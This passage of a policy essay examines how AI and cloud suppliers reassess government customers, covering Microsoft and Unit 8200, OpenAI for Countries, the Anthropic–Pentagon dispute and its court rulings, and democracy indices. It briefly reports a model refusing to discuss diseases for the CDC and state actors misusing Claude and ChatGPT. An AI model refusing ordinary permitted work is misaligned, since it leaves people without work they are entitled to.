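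In the seven weeks between the article and the cut-off, the unit had time to save both data that its officers believed was protecting Israelis from attack and recordings that Microsoft thought it should not have. A supplier can reduce the conflict between protecting lives and stopping misuse by giving notice before it ends services on which lives may depend, and little or none before it ends a use it has clearly forbidden. To do this, it needs to know what each service is used for, which Microsoft apparently did not.

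Hegseth's argument that elected governments should decide is weaker here than it was in the American dispute. The unit stored the calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who cannot vote in Israel's elections. Many governments also watch people who cannot vote for them, including asylum seekers and foreigners abroad. A supplier that defers to voters in those cases is deferring to people who are not the ones being watched.

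### War, occupation and declining democracies

Microsoft would not have spotted the risk of supplying Unit 8200 by checking a democracy index. Israel held competitive elections throughout, and Sariel's interest in tracking a whole population dates from 2015, when he was an intelligence officer responsible for the West Bank. Freedom House rates Gaza and the West Bank separately from Israel, so checking only Israel's rating would have left out the people at risk. Suppliers also need to ask where a customer will use a product and on whom.

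Some features of this case would be much the same in a country whose democracy was failing. After an attack or during unrest, a government may suddenly want to store and search far more data than it did when it signed the contract, and its purchases will show this before any law or democracy rating does. The supplier's local office is also likely to be the last to object. In Israel, some employees had served in the unit they were supplying, and their managers wanted the sale. In a backsliding country, local staff may also fear the ministry, so someone outside the country should review the storage bills and the engineers' messages.

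## OpenAI for Countries and the published rules of AI developers

Microsoft tightened its checks on government customers after one of them stored large numbers of intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. AI developers are now signing agreements with whole governments, sometimes covering ministries and schools at once, so they have even more reason to decide in advance what would make them reassess a partner. OpenAI has published such a rule, but it covers only police, military and intelligence work.

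### What OpenAI offers governments

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, offering to help governments build data centres on their own soil, give citizens a customised ChatGPT and jointly finance local start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data centre project. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) points out that OpenAI also needs growth abroad to make its enormous investments pay off.

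OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) listed eleven partners: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. A related scheme brings OpenAI's tools into national education systems, and its first members included Jordan and Kazakhstan. In May, Malta agreed to offer all its citizens ChatGPT Plus, the paid version (OpenAI, 2026). Chile joined on 17 November.

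These agreements commit governments to very different things. Chile's science ministry signed a non-binding memorandum on training civil servants, trying out AI on the ministry's paperwork and advising start-ups. It includes no commitment to invest or buy, and a joint team will draw up the first work plan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*).

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the emirates, went much further. Under one of four deals it signed on 2 November, OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications against the emirate's regulations, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decision and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. A separate five-year agreement will bring the models to government bodies, businesses and schools across the country (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

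Chile's joint team has a good opportunity to agree on when OpenAI would review the partnership. Chile is a stable democracy, so nobody would take a request for such an agreement as an accusation, and neither side has much to lose yet.

### How the United Arab Emirates counts as "democratic AI"

OpenAI says the programme spreads "democratic AI", which it defines as AI that protects and incorporates "long-standing democratic principles". Its examples are people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". All three concern AI and how people use it, and the definition does not require a partner to hold elections or have independent courts.

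This helps explain how the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties, became the first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, Emirati investment in American data centres and nationwide access to ChatGPT. The company later wrote that the partnership "anchors the region's democratic AI rails". The Preamble's *Partnering with an Authoritarian Regime* notes that the US State Department classifies the country as authoritarian.

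The Emirates could meet OpenAI's definition if something prevented the government from using AI to amass control. Courts, parliament and the press do this in a working democracy, but the safeguards in the Emirates are largely OpenAI's own terms and technical controls. OpenAI insists elsewhere that it is not the right body to oversee governments.

The first member of OpenAI for Countries was already authoritarian when OpenAI signed, so it is not a case of backsliding. But its membership sets an awkward precedent for partners that do decline. If Greece or Argentina lost its independent courts and competitive elections, it would still be no worse governed than that first member, and its government could fairly ask why OpenAI was objecting. OpenAI could still object to a particular use of its models, but it would struggle to justify leaving over the state of a country's institutions.

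OpenAI also considers close partnership with the US government the best way to spread democratic AI. But V-Dem lists the United States among the countries where democracy is declining, so a review that relied on the US government's judgment of a partner would depend on a government that may need review itself.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT adapted to the Emirates' language, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials told him that it was for the government's own use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* cites one source who said the Emirates wanted the chatbot to follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI's partner in the project, the Abu Dhabi company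 G42, is led by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the national security adviser, so the company adapting the model is hard to separate from the security services that might one day misuse it.

On the same day, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which sets out its rules for adapting models to particular countries. In every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI promises not to let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to erode participation in civic life. For products it provides directly to consumers, it also promises that adapting a model to a country will not change the substance or balance of the facts, though it may change the language or tone, and that users will be told when the law has led OpenAI to leave something out.

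A chatbot built with G42 for Emirati officials is probably not a consumer product, so OpenAI's promise about facts may not cover it. That matters less if officials only use it to draft letters, but if a ministry puts it on a public website, citizens could receive the government's version of events without the notice that ChatGPT would give them. OpenAI could prevent this by applying the promise to any version the public can use, whoever runs it.

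### When OpenAI would look again

OpenAI's launch announcement, its rules on adapting models and its paper on the programme's security do not describe how it would reassess a partner government whose conduct got worse. Individual contracts may contain such terms. The closest thing to a repeated check is OpenAI's promise, in the security paper, to evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model. This evaluation covers the dangers of the model and the safety of the place where it will run.

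OpenAI could easily review a partner government's conduct before supplying each new model. Governments want the newest models, so OpenAI has more leverage just before it supplies one than at almost any other time. New models also come out several times a year, far more often than most democracy ratings.

OpenAI's leverage in the Emirates depends partly on who controls the machines. The permit service runs on chips in Emirati data centres, through what Stanciuc describes as OpenAI's local inference service. The security paper promises that nobody will gain access to OpenAI's models without OpenAI's approval. If OpenAI can enforce that there, it could presumably withdraw the models and leave the chips behind, an option Telenor did not have with its interception equipment.

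Money may be a greater obstacle. Funds in the region have reportedly discussed joining a financing round worth $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign investor, is already a customer. OpenAI would find it harder to suspend a ministry if the same government's funds had just helped pay for its data centres.

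### The rules for security agencies

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its partnerships with security agencies and police forces. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the principles apply to existing partnerships as well as new ones, and David Kris, a national security expert, helped develop them.

Under its principles, OpenAI screens both partners and uses. It gives priority to governments that share its values, but allows that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those allies, it may consider strategic interests alongside human rights, oversight, the strength of the law and the risks of the particular deployment. It will refuse forbidden uses even for eligible partners.

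The principles also contain the clearest statement on reassessment in any of the OpenAI documents discussed here. OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end a partnership, or reassess whether the partner is eligible at all, in response to "sustained or systemic misalignment". This would let OpenAI respond to a pattern of conduct without first proving a particular breach. But the word "may" does not commit OpenAI to act, and "sustained or systemic" could encourage it to wait until the pattern is obvious. The principles do not name an event, such as a purge of judges, that would start a review.

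OpenAI forbids several uses of its technology that are typical of backsliding governments, including retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights and circumventing elections, audits and oversight. In the hypothetical interior ministry, the unit that kept files on journalists would probably break the rule against retaliation. But unless OpenAI judges lawfulness by international human rights standards, a ruling party can weaken that rule by making unauthorised reporting a crime.

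OpenAI's answer to the complaint that companies should not overrule elected governments is more careful than Hegseth's or Langley's. OpenAI accepts that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments "as long as" those governments are accountable to their publics and act within democratic, rule-of-law frameworks. A backsliding government stops meeting that condition gradually, but the principles include no way to decide when it has done so beyond "a set process" for applying the framework to new opportunities. OpenAI does not say who runs the process or whether anyone outside the sales and policy teams can start it.

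The hypothetical ministry's original contract, for translation and sorting, might not have counted as security work, and Abu Dhabi's food permits almost certainly do not. A partnership that starts in a civilian office could therefore run for years before the July principles applied to it, and OpenAI would first have to notice that the use had changed.

In August, OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for the public bodies that oversee security agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes tools that would let reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind a decision made with AI. These tools are a sensible response to the problem in Italy, where politicians searched Graphite's database through its own interface. But the oversight bodies will control what they find, and only authorised officials will see it. If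 a reviewer discovered that an agency was spying on editors, OpenAI might never hear about it. A governing party that had taken control of the oversight body could also stop the reviewer from investigating.

### Anthropic, Google and Mistral

Anthropic's published restrictions depend more on geography and ownership. Its list of supported countries leaves out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, wherever those organisations operate. It said it was concerned that such owners could be forced to share data or help their governments' intelligence services. The ownership rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but it does not address a supported country whose government begins repressing its critics.

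In June 2024 Anthropic began to tailor its usage policy for selected government customers where it judged the contract and safeguards strong enough. For example, it allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis but kept its bans on domestic surveillance and censorship. Its later dispute with the Pentagon was about how broad those exceptions should be.

In a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired obtained, Amodei accepted that investment from the Emirates and Qatar would probably enrich dictators, and said he was "not thrilled" about it. He argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier. He also recognised that the hope of further investment could give the investors soft power over the company, and proposed taking the money without agreeing to other demands. That policy may work while the investors ask for nothing, but it would be hard to maintain if Anthropic came to depend on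 them for its next funding round.

Google, by contrast, dropped its list of forbidden uses. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the applications it had said it would not pursue, including surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It replaced them with broader commitments to human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Employees who object to a surveillance contract can no longer point to a specific promise and have to argue about whether Google's due diligence was good enough.

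Developers outside the United States do not necessarily screen more. The French company Mistral has released several models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no list of forbidden uses. Mistral can choose the customers for its hosted services, but a government can download and use these models without telling Mistral anything.

| Published rules | What they screen | Is there a recheck? | Who decides? |
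|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Countries: launch, security and adaptation documents | Uses, through limits that apply everywhere | Only of risks before a new model is deployed | OpenAI, working closely with the US government |
| OpenAI's national security principles | Partner and use | Possible after "sustained or systemic misalignment"; no schedule | OpenAI, through an internal process |
| Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule | Country and owner | The announcement describes none for supported countries | Anthropic |
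| Google's 2025 AI principles | Uses, in general terms | Due diligence, with no schedule or trigger | Google |
| Mistral's Apache-licensed models | Nothing | None | Whoever has a copy |

None of these rules commits the developer to publishing a record of the governments it has refused or dropped. OpenAI compares its future decisions to case law, but it has promised to share the precedents only inside the company, as far as law and security allow. It could publish the number of government partnerships it has reviewed, restricted and ended, without naming anyone. NSO, which is not known for openness, published such figures for several years.

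Outside pressure has produced only a little more. Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May 2026 about the risks of military use. OpenAI replied a week later, but Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published the correspondence.

### State users who don't declare themselves

Some governments use AI models without signing an agreement with the developer. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but its October 2025 threat report described accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Some had asked for help with proposals to monitor social media. One had asked for help planning a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by Uyghurs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations after posing as a security firm testing defences.

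Checking the customer's identity is of little use here, because the customer lies about it or opens an ordinary account. The developers relied on what users asked for and how their accounts behaved. This probably catches careless users, such as an officer who explains that he wants to track Uyghurs, more often than careful ones.

The same problem can arise after a developer suspends an agency. If the interior ministry's press unit lost its official account, its officers could open personal ones the same day. The developer would need to look for similar requests from new accounts in the same country. It should do this carefully, because the journalists in the files may be using the same product to translate their own sources.

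Developers publish more about these hidden users than about their declared government customers. A threat report can describe an account's requests in detail because the developer owes that user no confidentiality. A ministry with a contract has much more privacy, even though it may be doing more harm.

### Should developers serve imperfect governments?

In its letter to Amnesty, OpenAI (2026) argued that states and other groups will use AI in conflict whatever one company does, so it is more useful to ask how to limit the harm. It said it wants to engage with democratic governments under clear rules and human oversight. In its July principles, OpenAI also says that if authoritarian states obtain advanced AI while the United States and its allies lack it, the balance of power could shift against human rights. These are reasonable arguments for serving flawed democracies, but much weaker ones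 for supplying an authoritarian ally, which can use the same capability against its own people.

A better argument for serving some bad governments is that students in Jordan and Kazakhstan did not choose their rulers, and a good tutor is useful to them under any regime. If OpenAI refused, their schools could turn to a downloadable model that nobody can withdraw, or to a supplier with no rules. A developer that runs the service itself can at least monitor some of its use and shut it off.

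Critics doubt that customising a product for such a government can be neutral. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* contrasts OpenAI's language about individual freedom with its partnerships with authoritarian governments. Its concern about censorship applies most strongly to the Emirati chatbot, where the requested changes reportedly included the government's political line. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* sets a stricter standard for armed conflict: a company that cannot meaningfully prevent or reduce the risk of serious abuse must not enter into a contract or fulfil one it has already signed. The second requirement is more demanding, because a developer would have to leave if its safeguards stopped working after signing.

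The longer a government depends on one developer, the harder it becomes to end the relationship. Privacy International warns that OpenAI and Anthropic entrenched themselves in the US government by offering their services for as little as $1, and that switching to another system later can be difficult. It recommends terms that let public bodies transfer to another supplier when a contract ends. Such terms would also help a developer cut off a ministry without leaving schools or clinics with no replacement.

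Even education contracts need some of the same care. Jordan has prosecuted activists using material from their seized phones. A pupil who asks an AI tutor about a protest also leaves a record, which is dangerous if the ministry can read it. Before renewing a school contract in such a country, a developer should find out who can open the pupils' conversations and whether anyone has asked for them.

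## Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift two limits on how the US military could use Claude, and the Department of War excluded the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts have since ruled differently on the exclusion.

In most of the earlier cases, a supplier reassessed its customer after someone produced evidence of misuse. Anthropic, which alleged no misuse, had to decide whether it could accept new terms that the Pentagon wanted.

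### The contract and its limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, with a ceiling of $200 million, to spread AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer. The ceiling is the most the department may spend, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic earned.

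The department accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years. Anthropic's usage policy for its platform partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. With those bans in place, the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans, so it relied on the department to follow them.

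### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow all lawful uses of Claude by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI service contracts. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from a published policy.

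Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. On surveillance, the company argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways lawmakers had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions where a mistake could kill people. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

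### The breakdown in February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth also threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government power over industry for national defence.

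These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. The government never invoked the Act against Anthropic, so the courts have not had to decide whether the government can use it to force a developer to drop its limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also said Anthropic would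 keep serving the department for up to six months.

Anthropic lost its customer but was still under orders to serve it. A developer that plans to leave a government contract should not assume it can choose when to stop serving the customer.

### The reasons the department gave

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The first, Section 3252, is a defence procurement provision that grew out of a 2010 effort to keep sabotaged components out of military systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Officials then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

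The justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He objected to terms that restricted the military more than the law did, and to Anthropic's increasingly "hostile" conduct in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander could reasonably be alarmed by the idea of telephoning a software company during a battle.

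Michael's last complaint concerned an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

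On the morning of 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". An official who believed that Anthropic might sabotage military software would be unlikely to send that message.

### The rulings of March and August

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Act to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

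Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She thought the government meant to punish the company. Lin's (2026) order restored the position of 27 February but left the department free to switch suppliers. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

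On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing before acting. She also found that Section 3252 did not apply, because it covers the risk that "an adversary" will subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

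Lin based much of her reasoning on the government's own behaviour. She cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act, the friendly email, and the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. She also asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

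### The ruling in the D.C. Circuit

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

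The disagreement was mainly about the word "manipulate". The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority used dictionary definitions to read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a supplier can pose this risk without a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

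The majority also considered Anthropic's evidence that it had no kill switch, but reasoned that the company can shape Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot make do with models "trapped in amber". The judges accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin had concluded from much the same record that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial motive for the department's actions.

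Henderson argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She thought Congress meant deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Her reading fits those words better. Under the majority's reading, almost any software licence that limits what the government can do could make the software's owner a security risk. The majority's best textual point is that the 2018 Act refers to "any person", while the older law refers to "an adversary".

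| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | No; it could hear Anthropic afterwards |
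| Result | Designation set aside, along with the wider bans | Exclusion stands |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the order to every federal agency and the ban on unrelated business with contractors have failed in court.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contrasts the panel's reliance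 on a dictionary with Congress's account of the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The government's argument

The government's case is stronger than the president's posts made it seem. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and judges interpret them. Soldiers and officials who break those laws can be prosecuted. If Anthropic thinks the law on surveillance is too weak, it can lobby Congress. A contract term that bans something Congress permits in effect lets a private company amend the law for the government.

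A more practical argument concerns war. A modern military buys software from hundreds of companies. If each added its own moral limits, officers would need to know which program they could use for which task, and a product might have a limit that nobody in the field had heard of. Adversaries would not have this problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical technology creates uncertainty in operations. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

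The argument does not depend on a kill switch either, because a language model is hard to inspect and its maker trains the next version. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A department that cannot fully check a model has to trust its maker, and can lose that trust without proof of wrongdoing.

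Most of this supports the department's right to buy from someone else, which nobody disputes. Lin acknowledged that right in both rulings, and Amodei had offered to help the department switch suppliers. It gives much less support to banning Anthropic from agencies with no part in national defence, or to stopping a company that supplies the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

The distrust would also justify excluding any developer. The department conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If Anthropic could hide a flaw in its next version, so could a competitor that had accepted every term. The department also tests each model before use and decides when to install a new one. The D.C. Circuit would answer that Anthropic had actually shown it was willing to limit Claude, but Anthropic had shown this by writing the limits into its terms.

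### When the law lags or weakens

Anthropic replied that lawful surveillance may still be dangerous, because legislators wrote the rules before AI had its current abilities. An agency may lawfully buy location records, collect public posts and search files it already holds. In the past it lacked the staff to combine all this into a file on each of several million people. A language model can do that work, and each step may still be legal.

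Finding out what the law permits also takes time. From 2006 a secret court approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned of it in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it. For nine years, a supplier bound by an "all lawful uses" clause would have had to treat the programme as lawful. Under such a clause, the government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and the people affected may never learn of a use they could challenge.

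The gap is wider in a country where democracy is declining, as Turkey's new laws showed. An "all lawful uses" clause then permits whatever the people it was supposed to restrain make lawful.

This reply doesn't fully answer the complaint about legitimacy. Nobody checks the supplier's judgment that a law is out of date, either. A different company might decide that the law on abortion or gun sales was inadequate and refuse police requests. Limits are easier to defend if the supplier announces them before the contract, applies them to every government and keeps them few. Anthropic's two bans only partly meet the second condition, because one covers mass surveillance of Americans but not of people elsewhere.

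The ban on autonomous weapons has a stronger justification, because a manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about where its product fails. But the department tests the models too, and could decide to accept the risk. And if a later Claude became reliable enough for these weapons, Anthropic would have to drop the ban or find another reason for it.

### A dispute about uses

Anthropic did not present its refusal as a judgment on American democracy. Its bans dated from about 2024, before the current administration took office. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he kept negotiating. After the government's ban, Anthropic briefed federal officials on Mythos and gave government partners access to it. Anthropic would presumably have behaved differently if it had thought the government was no longer democratic.

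Amodei came closer to the subject in an essay published in January, in which he called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Officials put the essay in the record of the case. But it concerns what any democracy might do with AI, and Amodei did not say that the United States had already done it.

Some commentators connect the dispute with democratic decline. Ryan, for example, compares it with cases in which governments used counter-terrorism powers against their critics. But nothing in the court record suggests that V-Dem's rating of the United States, or any other rating, influenced Anthropic.

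The case helps show what happens when a developer enforces a limit that a government wants removed. It is poor evidence of how a developer notices democratic backsliding, because Anthropic was not looking for it. The case also shows an advantage of limits on uses, since Anthropic could refuse mass surveillance without having to prove anything about the state of American courts or elections.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

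Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the ban. According to OpenAI's published account, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons where the rules require human control. OpenAI says the contract requires the department to follow the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if those rules later change. OpenAI soon added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

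For a supplier worried about backsliding, the most useful term in these agreements is the one that fixes the rules at the date of signing, so that a later government could relax the law without widening the contract. But the term also keeps the gaps that the law had at signing, which were the reason for Anthropic's ban, and it helps only if OpenAI learns that the department is relying on a newer rule.

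In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's technical safeguards "safety theater" and said much of the messaging about them was "straight up lies". OpenAI was a competitor that had just replaced his company, so this is not neutral evidence. OpenAI's control over its own safety systems, if it works as described, also goes further than anything Anthropic had.

The other two companies have published less. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the ban. Google reportedly agreed in April to any lawful government purpose. Its terms reportedly include a statement that its models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but give Google no veto over lawful operations. Google could cite that statement in a complaint, but the statement would not let it refuse a lawful use.

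Four suppliers faced the same demand, and the three that accepted it kept the business. A developer that refuses alone may have little effect on what the military does, as Microsoft found when Unit 8200 prepared to move its recordings elsewhere. The four might have obtained a common limit on domestic surveillance by negotiating together, but companies that agree on terms for a customer risk breaking competition law.

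### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration has proposed something similar for civilian contracts. Its March 2026 draft AI clause includes the irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose that Allison-Hope and Levine criticised. The clause would also bar models from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, and it would override conflicting commercial terms. A contractor that builds a product on another company's model would also be responsible for that model's developer.

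The draft responds to a reasonable complaint from agencies. A public health agency should not have to struggle to get its software to discuss diseases, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with Claude in 2025. The draft would settle such cases in the agency's favor in advance, but it would do the same for all other requests, including one to rank benefit claimants by what they post online, if a government lawyer had approved it.

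The clause would matter more for democratic backsliding than the Pentagon's policy does, because civilian agencies hold tax, health, immigration and benefits records, which a government can use against its critics without involving the army. Under an irrevocable licence, a supplier could not suspend service when an agency's conduct changed. US procurement law already restricts a contractor's right to stop work. A developer that wanted to keep any limits would have to negotiate them before signing or give up federal business.

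### What refusing cost Anthropic

The dispute hurt Anthropic before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic expected that the full ban, if it stood, would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

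Anthropic could survive this because most of its customers are not governments. A small developer that earned most of its income from one ministry probably could not, and it might not find lawyers who could win an injunction in 17 days. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

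The two rulings have conflicting implications for how a developer should refuse. Lin protected Anthropic largely because its public statements brought it under the First Amendment. A company that refused in private would have a weaker First Amendment claim. But those statements also seem to have enraged the officials who then punished Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit's view, silence would not have helped, because refusing the term was enough to justify exclusion.

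A developer can prepare for a dispute with its own government. It can limit how much of its income depends on federal agencies and their contractors, and find out which partners would have to drop it. It should also write down its reasons for each usage restriction beforehand. Anthropic benefited in San Francisco from months of polite emails showing that it had raised the same two objections throughout.

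Anthropic obtained a hearing, an injunction and a dissent from judges the government could not dismiss. This would not work as well in a country whose courts had already lost their independence. A developer that waits until the courts are weak to test a limit will have to enforce that limit without their help.

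## Whether democracy ratings would have given warning in time

A developer that wants to act while a customer's courts still work has to notice decline early. The simplest method is to tie contract reviews to a yearly democracy index such as V-Dem's, much as NSO uses several indices in its country scores. Past ratings of Hungary, Poland and Myanmar show roughly when such a rule would have triggered a review.

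### How V-Dem and Freedom House rate a country

V-Dem's liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1. Country experts, most of them academics, answer detailed questions about topics such as press censorship and the independence of judges. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes a target of five experts for each group of questions, at least three of them citizens or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem avoids recruiting people close to a party or senior officials. A statistical model adjusts for some experts rating more harshly than others and produces a best estimate with an uncertainty range.

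The index has two parts. E measures elections and the freedoms they depend on, and L measures courts, parliament and individual rights. V-Dem raises E to the power 1.585, which gives a smaller number, e, and then calculates:

score = 0.25e + 0.25L + 0.5eL

Hungary's figures for 2025 were E = 0.42 and L = 0.67, which makes e about 0.25. The three terms are then 0.06, 0.17 and 0.08, which add up to 0.32 when summed before rounding. Because the last term multiplies the two parts, good courts add less to the score where elections are poor.

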